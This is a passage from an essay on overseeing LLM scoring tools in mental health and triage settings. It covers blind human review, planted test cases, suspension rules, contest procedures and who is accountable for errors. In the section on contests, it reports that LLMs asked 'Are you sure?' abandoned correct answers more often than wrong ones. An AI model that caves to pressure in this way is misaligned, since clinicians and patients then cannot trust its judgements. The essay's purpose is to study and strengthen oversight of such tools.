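Clegg and colleagues are also sceptical of the score itself. In the model's description, coverage was calculated as the number of matched risks divided by the specialist's total, but the prompt it had written for the adjudicator didn't contain that formula. Even with the formula in the prompt, an LLM may generate a plausible number without doing the division, so they want ordinary software to do the arithmetic, though a model would still have to match "arterial oxygen saturation" with "SpO₂". The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies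 without specifying by how much. Marking down "low oxygen" for lacking a number could send a case to a human even though the anaesthetist already knows what to do.

The researchers had to shorten most of the agents' instructions because long ones confused the models. They also shortened the lists of critical items, which made the specialist briefs more consistent, but an item removed from the list can't trigger the limit of 69. They report no error rates because the system was an illustration. They found that matching the extracts to the briefs could be slow. Human review of such a case could take much longer than five minutes.

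For safety plans, a clinic could run two models and review the entries they score differently. Suppose each model misjudges 230 of 1,000 entries, about the rate in the safety plan study, and that when both misjudge an entry they give it the same wrong score. If their errors were independent, the models would disagree on about 354 entries, and about 53 shared errors would go unreviewed. If half of each model's errors were shared, they would disagree on only 230 entries, and 115 errors would go unreviewed. The review queue would be about a third shorter, which a manager could easily mistake for better scoring. The clinic therefore also needs to review a random sample of the entries on which the models agree.

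### Choosing reviewers and hiding the score

Reviewers need training in the rubric as well as clinical experience. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged LLMs' answers to health questions and similar output. Most panels had five members or fewer, and the most common evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty. The studies often used rating scales the researchers had devised themselves, and five studies didn't define what they were rating. The studies often listed their evaluators' subjectivity as a limitation. A clinic that asks two senior colleagues to "check the scores" without training them would have the same problem.

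The clinician who wrote the plan knows what the patient meant, but she has an interest in a higher score. Her line manager is more detached, though one who also decides on promotions may find it hard to judge a single entry separately from their general opinion of her. A trained colleague from another team is usually a better first reviewer, provided they can ask her about the context later.

Seeing the model's score first can anchor a reviewer's own score. In blind re-scoring, she first sees the plan and the rubric, but not the model's score, its reason or the clinician's name, and records her own score. The software then reveals the model's score and reason, along with any comment from the clinician, and she makes a final decision. The system keeps both of her scores, so the clinic can see how often the model's output changed her mind and whether the change was for the better.

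Hiding the score is not enough if the reviewer can guess it. Someone who receives only low-scoring entries knows that each one got a 0 or a 1. Adding the 60 sampled top-scoring entries to the 382 low-scoring ones doesn't help much, because 86% of the entries would still be low-scoring. The clinic could instead start each month with a batch of 60 low-scoring and 60 top-scoring entries in random order, and leave the other 322 low-scoring entries for afterwards. This takes no extra time, since the reviewer would read all of these entries anyway.

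To estimate the overall error rate from the mixed batch, the clinic has to weight the low and top scores by how often each normally occurs. In the study, trained raters disagreed with 52.5% of the low scores and 4.6% of the top ones. The simple average is 29%, but low scores are only 38% of the total, so the weighted rate is 23%.

### Second readers

A reviewer who disagrees with the model may be wrong, so a second reader scores the entry independently. If the two readers differ, a third person decides the score. Second readings also measure how closely the clinic's own reviewers agree, which is missing from the safety plan study.

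Having two people read every low score would double the 32 hours. It is cheaper to give a second reader only the entries where the first reviewer and the model disagree, which would be about 201 of the 382 if the reviewer scored exactly like the study's raters. (They comprise the 187 false lows and about 14 entries that the model scored 1 and raters would score 0.)

But if only disagreements lead to a second reading, a busy reviewer soon learns that agreeing with the model makes less work for everyone. The clinic can counter this by also sending the second reader a random tenth of the entries where the first reviewer agreed. This would add about 18 entries and bring the total time for second readings to about 18 hours a month.

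Clinics that can't give every score a second reading should reserve second readings for scores that someone might use against a clinician, because an undetected error does more harm there than in private feedback.

### Allowing enough time

Review has to fit into paid working hours. Clegg and colleagues point out that human review quickly becomes a bottleneck in systems that rely on it. A supervisor who has 16 hours for 32 hours of work has to read twice as fast or let a backlog build up. A falsely low score in that backlog may reach the clinician uncorrected.

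A better response is to select 191 of the 382 low scores at random, review them properly and withhold the rest from clinicians. This loses half of the intended feedback, including some that was right, but clinicians who receive a low score will know that a person has read the entry. Releasing all 382 after a hurried look would give them the same assurance, though each entry would have been checked much less carefully.

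The monthly total of triage scores is a poor guide to how many reviewers a hospital needs. A nurse who can review 20 scores an hour can keep up with an average of 12 arrivals an hour, but not with 35 an hour on a winter evening, when a patient with a wrong score may also wait longest. The hospital needs a rule for those hours, such as not using the scores to order the queue whenever reviewers are more than ten minutes behind.

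### Recording results and finding patterns

A useful record of a review contains the model's original score, the reviewer's blind score, the final score and the reason for any change. It also identifies the versions of the model, prompt and rubric. Without these, nobody can tell later whether a cluster of errors began with a software update. If the final score replaces the original in the database, the clinic loses its evidence of how the tool performed.

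Short categories make the reasons for disagreement easier to count. The York design classifies each disagreement as a miss, an assertion without evidence, a direct contradiction or a case with too little evidence to decide, and grades it as minor, moderate or major. For safety plans, more practical categories might be "the software split the entry", "the model overlooked a detail", "the rubric is unclear" and "the wording makes sense to the patient".

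Each of these reasons calls for a different response. If 40 false lows in a month come from sentences that run over two lines, a developer can fix how the software splits the text. If two trained readers often disagree over the same criterion, the clinic has to clarify the rubric, because a better model won't help. If false lows occur mostly among patients who speak little English, the clinic should stop showing scores for that group until it has tested a remedy. How often clinicians contest scores and how often they win can also reveal a pattern, but only among the people who complain.

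A clinic that uses these errors to improve the prompt has to test the new prompt on other entries, because good results on the same entries would show only that the developer had fixed those examples.

### Planted test cases

The record of reviewers' changes doesn't show which errors they missed. A clinic can measure this by adding test entries for which a panel has already agreed on the right score. In the blind stage, these entries test whether the reviewer applies the rubric correctly. The software can then show her a deliberately wrong model score to test whether she gives up a correct judgement. Other test entries should carry a correct model score, to measure how often she replaces it with a wrong one.

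The best test entries are real errors from earlier months, with identifying details removed, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Test entries should be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. Staff should know that the clinic uses them but not which entries they are, and no test score should reach a patient's record or a clinician's file. In triage, planting a wrong score on a waiting patient would be unsafe, so a hospital has to use past or simulated cases away from the live queue.

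Twenty test entries take less than two hours a month. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. A sample this size is enough to detect that reviewers have stopped checking, but not to rank one reviewer above another.

### When to suspend the tool

A clinic should write its rules for suspending the tool before first using it, when nobody has poor results to defend. The rules must specify which figure triggers a suspension, who can order one and how staff will work without the tool.

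A possible rule for safety plans is to suspend the scores if reviewers find six or more weak entries in the monthly sample of 60 top scores. At the study's error rate, this would happen by chance about once every 17 months. If the rate of undeserved top scores doubled, the rule would have about a 48% chance of triggering in any one month and about a 73% chance within two months. A limit of four would detect the change sooner but cause many more false alarms.

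Some errors seem serious enough to justify suspending the tool after a single case, but a clinic should first check how often the tool is known to make them. For example, a clinic might decide that the tool must never give a top score to an essentially empty entry. In the study, the model made this error with 5 of 772 warning signs. At that rate, it would make the error six or seven times in a month of 1,000 entries. A clinic that considers this error intolerable shouldn't start using the tool in its present form.

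During a suspension, the software can keep scoring without showing clinicians the results, so that the clinic can investigate the fault and test a repair. Someone also has to trace the wrong scores that people have already used. For safety plans, this could mean calling patients whose plans wrongly got a top score and completing the plans with them. An emergency department needs nurses who can assign urgency without the tool, and they will need regular practice if the model normally does it first.

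### When the model, the prompt or the patients change

A tool that passed its first test can become less accurate even if nobody in the clinic changes it. Rotalinti (2026) explains in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* that new measuring technology and changes in the patient population can undermine the assumptions behind a medical AI product's authorisation. A good result elsewhere also does not replace a local test. Karin Dembrower, a breast radiologist who led a validation study of mammography software, told Karolinska Institutet (2026) that all algorithms perform very well in their manufacturers' own studies. She considers an independent evaluation essential where staff will use the product.

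Researchers at the same Swedish university developed AEGIS, a framework for managing such changes, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, it separates two decisions. The first is whether a new version of a model may go into use. The version can be approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review or rejected. The second is whether the version already in use needs a closer look, for which AEGIS has an independent alarm. The framework supports these decisions, but manufacturers and regulators remain responsible for them.

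It helps to decide separately whether to adopt an update and whether to keep using the current tool, because the current tool may be producing too many errors even when a clinic is right to reject the update. A clinic that asked only which version was better would then keep the current tool and might never consider using neither.

Clinical review suits changes that help some people and harm others. Suppose an update to the safety plan rater cuts the share of low scores that are wrong from 49% to 30%, but raises the share of undeserved top scores from 5% to 9%. Clinicians would get fairer feedback, but more patients would go home with weak plans that nobody had questioned. An overall accuracy figure can't show whether that is an improvement.

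The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that detects sepsis in past intensive-care data and on one that outlines brain tumours in scans. Farhad Abtahi, one of them, told Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and validation. An LLM that a clinic uses over the internet may be less stable, because the supplier can replace it. The clinic should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier changes it. The clinic also has to treat a new prompt as a new version, since changing a few words can lower many entries' scores from 2 to 1.

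A fixed reference set helps the clinic tell whether the tool or the plans have changed. The clinic keeps, say, 200 entries with agreed human scores and has the tool score them every month and after every update. Suppose the share of low scores in new plans rises from 38% to 50%. If the scores on the reference set have changed too, the cause is probably in the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. If they haven't, the plans themselves have probably changed, perhaps because of a new form or a new group of patients. The scores may still be right. Newsbeast likewise treats shifts in data generally as a reason to check a model's performance, not as proof of error. Only fresh human scores for the new plans can show whether the tool is scoring them correctly, because the reference set doesn't include those plans.

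### How review becomes a formality

A reviewer can click "approve" on every entry without reading the plans, so a report that "a clinician reviewed 100% of low scores" can be true even if she read none of them. Time per entry gives a first indication of whether she did. A supervisor who gets through 382 low scores in four hours has spent an average of 38 seconds on each, when the clinic planned five minutes. Some entries take only seconds to judge, so speed alone proves little, but long runs of approvals on the last afternoon of the month would be hard to explain unless she had approved plans without reading them.

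The share of scores a reviewer changes is more informative, provided the clinic knows what share to expect. A reviewer who judged like the study's raters would change 53% of the low scores. If she changes only 5% of them, either the tool has become much better or she has stopped questioning it. For top scores, though, 5% is about right. The clinic therefore has to look at low and top scores separately. It shouldn't set a target for either share, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct scores.

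The mixed batch can be used to distinguish the two explanations. Its 60 low scores are a random selection from the same month as the other 322, so the tool's error rate should be about the same in both groups. If the reviewer scores half of the entries higher than the model did when she can't see its score, but only a tenth when she can, she is either deferring to the visible score or reading less carefully, and the tool hasn't improved. If she also catches fewer planted errors, that would support the same conclusion.

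When a supervisor stops reviewing scores carefully, the remedy depends on the cause. If she has 16 hours for 32 hours of work, she needs fewer scores to review, since reminding her to be vigilant won't give her more time. If she has the time but has found that her corrections never lead to a repair or a better rubric, the clinic has to start acting on them.

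## How a low score is contested

Even a careful review programme misses some wrong scores, because nobody checked them or the reviewer made a mistake, so people need a way to challenge their scores themselves. Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing contestability*, proposed this as a new design principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. They were building CORE-MI, software that rates recorded sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as heavy drinking. CORE-MI was meant to give therapists feedback on things like empathy and open questions without making them wait for an expert to listen to the session. It is older than today's LLMs, but its purpose was much the same as that of the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater.

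Hirsch and colleagues wanted therapists to be able to dispute these ratings because lives and livelihoods can depend on them. One of their cases is a therapist whose score drops because she adapts to an intoxicated patient. She might ask short closed questions because the patient can't follow open ones. A trained human rater who counted open questions would also mark her down, so a more accurate model would give her the same score. She needs to explain her reasons to someone who can decide that the score shouldn't count.

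The paper suggests that developers release a system in phases, starting with expert users who have an incentive to report errors. It also suggests that users be able to break a total score into its parts and trace each part to what produced it. Users should also be able to record their disagreement, which helps developers watch for misuse and bias. These measures make errors easier to find and report, but they don't oblige anyone to decide a particular dispute.

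### What patients need to know

Ploug and Holm (2020) make a similar criticism of the design approach in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*. They argue that it improves a system before a patient receives a decision but doesn't specify the patient's right to challenge that decision. They also think a right to say "I disagree" is worth little by itself, because a patient needs information to contest a diagnosis effectively. They list thirteen items of information under four headings. The last column of the table applies each heading to an LLM score that marks a patient as less urgent.

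| Dimension | Information the patient needs | What a patient might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of personal data | Types of data; their sources | The score relied on a medication list that was a year old. |
| Bias | Training data; who labelled it; tests for bias | Nobody tested the model on patients who speak through an interpreter. |
| Performance | Accuracy; how developers tested it; key indicators; alternatives; what would lead to reconsideration | The score relied on a normal pulse, which has since risen. |
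| Division of labour | Role of the AI; role of the staff; who is responsible | A nurse confirmed the score without examining the patient. |

Ploug and Holm say a hospital should tell every patient when a clinician has used AI advice, and have the rest of the thirteen items ready for anyone who contests it. The hospital should also train staff to explain the information and help patients judge whether they have grounds to contest the advice.

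Parts of the list fit LLMs badly, because Ploug and Holm had in mind models that learn from medical cases labelled by people. A hospital that uses a supplier's general-purpose LLM usually can't say which texts the model learned from. But it can disclose the prompt, the rubric and the results of its own tests, and the patient can probably learn more about the score from these.

In a later paper, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm argue that current methods of explaining AI don't answer many of the questions patients reasonably ask. A patient may want to know why the doctor followed the AI's advice, or which other diagnoses the doctor considered. A list of the features that influenced the model answers neither question. They add that some requests for an explanation are better understood as attempts to contest a decision. A hospital that answers "Why did I have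 to wait?" with a technical account of its triage model may have missed that the patient is disputing the decision.

### Evidence that a score is wrong

Even a good explanation of a score rarely shows that the score is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which means learning how to get a better decision next time. A common kind of explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For a safety plan, it might be "this entry would score 2 if it named a feeling". That helps the clinician rewrite the entry, but it doesn't tell her whether the original score was right.

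Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own variations on the model a limited number of times. Suppose the model scores "I go quiet around my kids" as 1. If the clinician then submitted "I don't want to talk to my kids" and it scored 2, the model would be treating two similarly specific entries differently.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, help to explain how much such a test can prove. They distinguish three decisions about a person i:

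- d\*(i) is the decision that matches the facts, such as a loan for someone who will repay it.
- d(x) is the decision that the person's true characteristics x would justify, given the risk of error that the decision-maker accepts.
- d̂(x̃) is the decision the system actually makes, using an imperfect model and recorded characteristics that may be wrong.

A person has the strongest case with evidence that d̂(x̃) ≠ d\*(i), and a weaker but still good one with evidence that d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). The clinician's test shows that the model is probably wrong about one of two similar entries, but the wrong score could be the 2, so the test establishes neither inequality.

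Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. The first is incorrect information, such as half a sentence that the software scored as a complete entry. The second is evidence the system ignored that outweighs the evidence it used. The third is disagreement between equally well-supported models.

The results in *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* show when disagreement between models would help a clinician contest a low score. For warning signs, LLaMA 3 did significantly better than GPT-4 and o3-mini, so a higher score from either of those two would be weak evidence against a low score from LLaMA 3. For making the environment safe, o3-mini did best, but not significantly better than either of the others. A clinician whose entry got a 0 from o3-mini and a 1 from LLaMA 3 would therefore have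 a stronger case for contesting the 0, though a study of this size can't prove that the two models are equally good.

The framework fits loans better than safety plans. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether a warning sign was specific enough. The closest substitute is the score trained raters give without seeing the model's. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave out challenges to the decision-maker's own standards, so their framework wouldn't help the therapist with the intoxicated patient.

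Huang and Grote point out that the person affected by a score bears the burden of proving it wrong. That burden would be unfair to clinicians contesting the safety plan rater's scores, because about half of its low scores for warning signs are false. A clinician who contests one has about an even chance of being right before she presents any evidence. The clinic should re-score the entry as soon as she gives a plausible reason and obtain any evidence she can't get herself, such as another model's score.

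### A procedure for contests

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test for any such procedure. People should be able to see how to challenge a decision, have it reconsidered promptly and impartially, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

A clinician can't contest a score she doesn't know about, so the clinic first has to make sure that scores sent only to a supervisor's dashboard also reach her before anyone uses them. She also needs the full rubric, the model's reason for the score, and the exact text the model received, since the plan on her screen won't show whether the software cut a sentence in two. The clinic's contract with the supplier should guarantee that she and the reviewer can both see this material.

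She then states what she wants changed and why. Most reasons fall under one of four grounds.

| Ground | Example | Who can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | The software scored half of a sentence that ran over two lines. | Anyone who compares the scored text with the plan |
| Missing context | "Client declined to answer" scores 0, but the session notes show that the clinician asked twice. | A trained rater who can read the notes |
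| Misapplied criterion | An entry scores 1 although it is as specific as the rubric's own example of a 2. | A trained rater who hasn't seen the score |
| Unsuitable criterion | A patient with a learning disability wants short, plain entries, and the rubric treats them as vague. | The person in charge of the rubric, with clinical advice |

The last ground, that the criterion is unsuitable, should be kept separate from the others because a second rater who applies the same criterion correctly will give the same low score. The clinic could then wrongly conclude that the complaint had no merit.

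While a score is being contested, the clinic needs a temporary rule that guards against the more harmful mistake. If the score concerns a clinician's work, the clinic should mark it as disputed and leave it out of averages and appraisals. If a contested triage score marks a patient as less urgent, staff should treat the patient as more urgent until someone has examined them. If an AI judge has marked a draft as unreliable, the draft should stay on hold until someone has checked it. The clinic also needs a deadline for settling the contest, and a disputed score about a clinician's work should lapse if the clinic misses it.

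Someone who hasn't seen the score then scores the entry again. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe three proposals for disagreements between a clinician and an AI system. The clinician could defer to the system, overrule it or get a second human opinion. Contesting a score would be pointless if clinicians had to defer, and clinicians who could overrule scores of their own work could raise any score they disliked. Contests about a clinician's work therefore need a second human opinion. As in routine blind review, the clinic should mix contested entries with ordinary ones so that the rater can't guess the model's score.

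The same model can't provide this second opinion. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test of ten LLMs on written cases. When researchers asked "Are you sure?" without adding clinical information, the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. A model raising a score because a clinician objects is therefore poor evidence that she was right. Letting clinicians argue with the model would also favour the most persistent ones.

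The decision should address the clinician's reason for contesting the score and name whoever decided the challenge. If she wins, changing the score may not be enough. Someone may already have booked her on a training course because of it, or copied it into an appraisal, and the clinic has to undo those steps too. The clinic should then look for other entries with the same error, including those of clinicians who never complained.

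### Who may contest

The clinician who wrote a safety plan should be able to contest its score, and so should a colleague who takes over the patient's care. The patient, who helped write the plan, may disagree if a low score leads the clinician to change it, but shouldn't need a formal contest because they can ask to keep the wording. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* summarises a framework by Alfrink and colleagues that also includes tools for scrutiny by third parties. In a clinic, a staff representative or patient group could use these tools to raise a pattern that no single case reveals, such as consistently lower scores for plans written with an interpreter.

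When an LLM scores another AI system's output, clinicians who know the patient are often best placed to contest a low score. For example, if VeriFact marks a true statement as unsupported, a doctor who was at the bedside can quickly correct the error by documenting what happened.

*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a systematic review, found that patients stress their right to question AI judgements and demand corrections when the data or assumptions are wrong. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that consenting to the use of AI is not the same as being able to contest its results, and that patients should be able to obtain human review or a further clinical assessment.

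An appeal would come much too late for a patient whom a model has wrongly scored as less urgent, so this patient needs immediate access to a clinician. Anyone in the waiting room should be able to tell a nurse that they feel worse or that something is wrong, and the nurse should reassess them within minutes. They shouldn't have to give a reason or even know that a score exists. Relatives should be able to ask on the patient's behalf, since the sickest patients may be confused or unable to speak, and staff should regularly check on people who don't ask.

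The nurse should examine the patient before looking at the model's score and have the authority to move the patient up the queue immediately. The hospital can investigate the score later. If it required a formal contest before moving anyone up, the sickest patients would have the most trouble starting one.

### One contest from start to finish

The model has scored the entry "I go quiet around my kids" 1 out of 2, and the stated reason is lack of detail. The clinician leaves the wording unchanged, finishes the session and clicks "Dispute score" that afternoon.

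The clinician can see that the model received the complete text, so there was no factual error. She could explain that the patient withdraws from her children before a crisis, but the rubric assesses only what is written in the entry. Her best ground is that a criterion was misapplied. She writes that her patient's words describe the same kind of behaviour as the rubric's example of a 2, "Don't want to talk to anyone", and also mention who is present. The software marks the score as disputed, removes it from her average and sets a deadline of five working days for a decision.

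Two days later, a trained colleague from another team receives the entry in a batch of ten, with the rubric but no names or scores. She considers a 1, the rubric's score for unclear situations such as "Relationship problems". But this entry names a behaviour the patient could notice in herself, so she gives it a 2. The software shows her the model's score and the clinician's argument only after she has scored it. She keeps her 2 and writes: "Describes a specific behaviour and setting, comparable to the rubric's example."

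The clinic changes the score to 2 and keeps the original 1 on record as a model error. A quality lead searches for other entries about withdrawing from family that scored 1. She finds eleven from the past two months and sends them for blind re-scoring too. If most of them should also have scored 2, the developer can add an example to the prompt and test the new version on other entries.

If the colleague had also given the entry a 1, a second rater would have scored it blind. If both raters had given it a 1, the clinic would have refused the change, explained why and told the clinician how to appeal to a panel outside her team. If they had disagreed, the fairest result would have been to leave the score out of any assessment of her work, because a clinic can't reasonably hold a score against her when its own trained raters don't agree on it.

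### Why few contests don't prove accuracy

Managers would be wrong to take a small number of contests as a sign that the scores are right, as health insurance in the United States shows. Insurers there often require approval before a treatment, and the patient or doctor can appeal a refusal. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide coverage under the public Medicare programme, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

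That comes to about 380,000 successful appeals, or 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million denials the insurers would have reversed had they been appealed, so the true share of reversible denials could be anywhere from 9%, if insurers would have upheld all of them, to 98%, if they would have reversed them all.

The latest figures, for 2025, have the same gap. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials. The rate hasn't necessarily fallen from 80.7%, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at large insurers. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports 0% approved on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none.

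The appeal rate also depends on things other than error. In 2024, it ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements informally or hesitate to appeal against their own organisation. Clinicians who contest scores from their employer's software are in a similar position.

The analogy with insurance denials has limits. KFF warns that a reversal doesn't prove the first decision wrong, because the doctor may have supplied a missing document later. An insurer also saves money by denying care, whereas a clinic gains nothing obvious from a false low. Finally, a denial can stop a patient's treatment, while a clinician can ignore a low score in private feedback. This suggests that clinicians would contest false lows even less often than denials.

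In the earlier example of clinics that score 1,000 warning signs a month, 187 of the 382 low scores are false. If clinicians contested one in ten of the false lows and one in fifty of the other low scores, the clinics would receive about 23 contests, and about 19 would succeed. A manager could report that 94% of low scores went unchallenged, although only about half of those were right. The 83% success rate would be just as misleading, making low scores look less accurate than they are, because it would mostly reflect which scores clinicians chose to contest.

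Many wrongly low scores would go uncontested because the clinician would rewrite the entry instead. She might do this even if she thought the original was fine, since editing a few words is quicker than explaining why they were good enough.

Contests reveal even less about false highs. A clinician who gets an undeserved top score has no reason to complain and may not realise the score is wrong. Her patient has the most to lose from a vague plan but probably never sees the score. If clinicians had contested every false low in the safety plan study and won, the average score for warning signs would have risen from 1.59 to 1.78, above the trained coders' average of 1.73. Scores would then have been slightly too high on average instead of too low, because the only remaining errors would have been false highs.

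Correcting only the scores that clinicians contest can make comparisons between them unfair. If two clinicians write equally good plans but only one contests her wrongly low scores, she will have the higher average. A clinic should therefore not compare clinicians on scores that nobody has reviewed, and it still needs to review random samples, however many contests it receives.

### Fear, time and token appeals

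A clinician may be afraid to contest a score if the manager who writes her appraisal also handles the contest. Patients may worry that a complaint will affect their care. The clinic can reduce these fears by sending contests to someone outside the clinician's management line and keeping them out of her personnel file. Keeping the manager from learning who complained is more reassuring than promising not to retaliate. For scores that could affect someone's job, the clinic should also re-score every low one automatically, so that nobody has to ask.

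Time is another obstacle. In *Heart2Mind*, Nguyen, Rahimi and colleagues describe a system that predicts psychiatric disorders from heartbeat recordings and lets clinicians challenge its predictions in a conversation with an LLM. The median conversation took 8.3 minutes and four turns. That is three-quarters as long as the median consultation in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, though it may be reasonable for a diagnosis. The conversations also had a reading level of about the third year of university, so many patients would find a similar system hard to use.

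A clinician should be able to contest a safety plan score in paid time, by choosing a ground and writing one sentence. If this takes her 3 minutes, and the clinic needs 5 minutes to re-score the entry and 5 to write a decision, each contest takes 13 minutes. The 23 contests would take about 5 hours a month, but contesting all 187 false lows would take about 41. Reviewing all 382 low scores before anyone saw them would take 32 hours. With a tool that makes this many errors, checking low scores first and keeping contests for the reviewers' mistakes is fairer and takes less time than having clinicians contest every false low.

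Some appeal processes offer no real review. For example, the reviewer may lack the power to change the score, or may read only the model's reason for it. Standard replies and decisions made within seconds are warning signs. A very low success rate may be another, but it could also mean that earlier reviews had already removed most of the errors. The clinic can test the process by appealing a few scores that a panel already knows to be wrong. If the reviewer rejects most of these appeals, the process isn't working.

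Independent review also gives the first reviewer a reason to be careful. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans and insurers on the federal marketplace have no automatic review, and in 2025 they reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that the US health department's inspector general has suggested automatic review as a possible explanation. The programmes differ in many other ways, so the figures don't prove that automatic review caused the difference, but a clinic could adopt the idea cheaply by sending every contest it refuses to a rater at another clinic.

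### Writing to please the scorer

Clinicians can avoid low scores without contesting them or writing better plans. On the original scale, a clinician can turn a 2 into a 3 by describing a second symptom in similar detail. Extra warning signs can raise a plan's score but never lower it, since only the best three count. A clinician could also copy the rubric's example phrases for a 3, such as "Feeling trapped and stuck". If a patient declines to answer, an invented answer would score higher than a note that the patient declined.

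These tricks produce plans that score well but may fail the patient, who has to use the plan in a crisis and may not recognise a warning written in someone else's words. But a clinician who gets a 1, asks the patient another question and writes down the answer is using the feedback as its designers intended, not gaming the score.

Making scores contestable also makes them easier to game. Clinicians need the rubric and its examples to contest a score, but they could use the same material to tailor their entries to the model. The repeated tests that Huang and Grote propose would make this even easier, because a clinician could keep changing an entry until it scored 2. Limiting the number of tests would make gaming harder, and keeping scores out of pay decisions would leave less to gain from it. These measures are better than hiding the rubric, which would leave honest clinicians unable to contest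 falsely low scores while others could still learn by trial and error what scores well.

A clinic can also search for identical phrases in different patients' plans. Many patients do sleep badly before a crisis, so a repeated phrase is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove copying. A more direct check is to ask a sample of patients at their next appointment what each warning sign means and whether the words are their own. The sample should include patients whose plans got top scores. If one of them can't explain a high-scoring entry, its score may be too high, and no clinician would contest it.

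## Who answers for a score and for what is done about it

A clinician who successfully contests her score gets it corrected, but that doesn't settle who has to explain the error or bear its consequences. Suppose a wrongly low score leads a clinician to rewrite a warning sign, and the patient doesn't recognise the new wording in a crisis. The developer built the model, the clinic chose to show its scores, and the clinician changed the wording, so each could blame one of the others.

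### Dividing the duties

A sensible rule is to give each duty to whoever has the power, information and time to carry it out. The table applies this rule to the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model, the prompt and the way the software splits the text | Publishing error rates for each score, announcing changes and repairing faults |
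| Hospital or clinic | Whether to use the tool, for which patients and with how many reviewers | Testing it on local plans, paying for review time and suspending it if it fails |
| Manager who uses the scores | What follows from a score | Using scores only where the evidence supports it, and leaving disputed ones out of appraisals |
| Reviewing clinician | Her own judgement of the score | Comparing the score with the plan and recording what she finds |
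| Treating clinician | What she asks, writes and does for the patient | The care she gives, including her reasons for following or overriding a score |

One organisation can have several of these roles. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and so take on the developer's duties too. A clinic that writes its own prompt for a general-purpose LLM is in a similar position, because the supplier never tested that prompt.

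Each duty needs a named person, because a list of roles still leaves room for what Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them to account. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites this problem as one reason accountability for software fails.

That person also needs the means to carry it out. If a clinic gives a supervisor 16 hours to do 32 hours of review, the clinic should answer for the entries she couldn't read. But if she marks those entries as reviewed and tells nobody, she should answer for that.

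### Four cases

Two entries show how responsibility is divided. The model gives "Relationship problems" a 1, as trained raters would. It also gives "I go quiet around my kids" a 1, which is too low. The treating clinician can follow or override either score.

| Case | What the treating clinician should explain | What others should explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right score followed | What she asked the patient, and how the new wording reflects the answer | Usually nothing, unless a manager also used the score for something else |
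| Right score overridden | Why she left a vague entry as it was | The clinic: whether she had time to improve the entry and knew what the score meant |
| Wrong score followed | Why she changed words that her patient understood | The developer: why the model misjudged the entry. The clinic: what it had told her about the error rate. Any reviewer who approved the score: what she compared it with |
| Wrong score overridden | Very little, since she was right | The developer: why the model misjudged the entry. The manager: why the 1 still counts in her average, if it does |

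Overriding a correct score can be good care. If the patient becomes acutely suicidal halfway through the session, the clinician should arrange emergency help and leave "Relationship problems" as it is. Anyone judging her decision later should consider what she knew at the time. She couldn't have known for certain whether the score was right, and about half of the tool's low scores for warning signs are false, so an override alone is not evidence of carelessness.

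Blame is hardest to divide when someone follows a wrong score. In the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians kept believing an AI's classification even when their patients' recoveries contradicted it, so it is often unfair to blame a clinician for not noticing an error. It is fairer when the score is for a safety plan, because the clinician heard what the patient meant and can reread the entry in seconds. A triage nurse with a full waiting room has much less opportunity to notice an error, so the hospital has more to answer for.

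A wrongly high score doesn't excuse the clinician either, because she wrote the vague entry and the score doesn't make it any clearer to the patient. But the clinic should have to say whether anyone was checking a sample of the entries that got top scores.

The developer is still responsible for explaining and fixing a wrong score when a clinician overrides it and nobody is harmed, because the next clinician may follow the same kind of score.

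### Why the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, blame may not follow this division. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had limited control over fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A jammed valve let cooling water drain away, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters that set off the accident.

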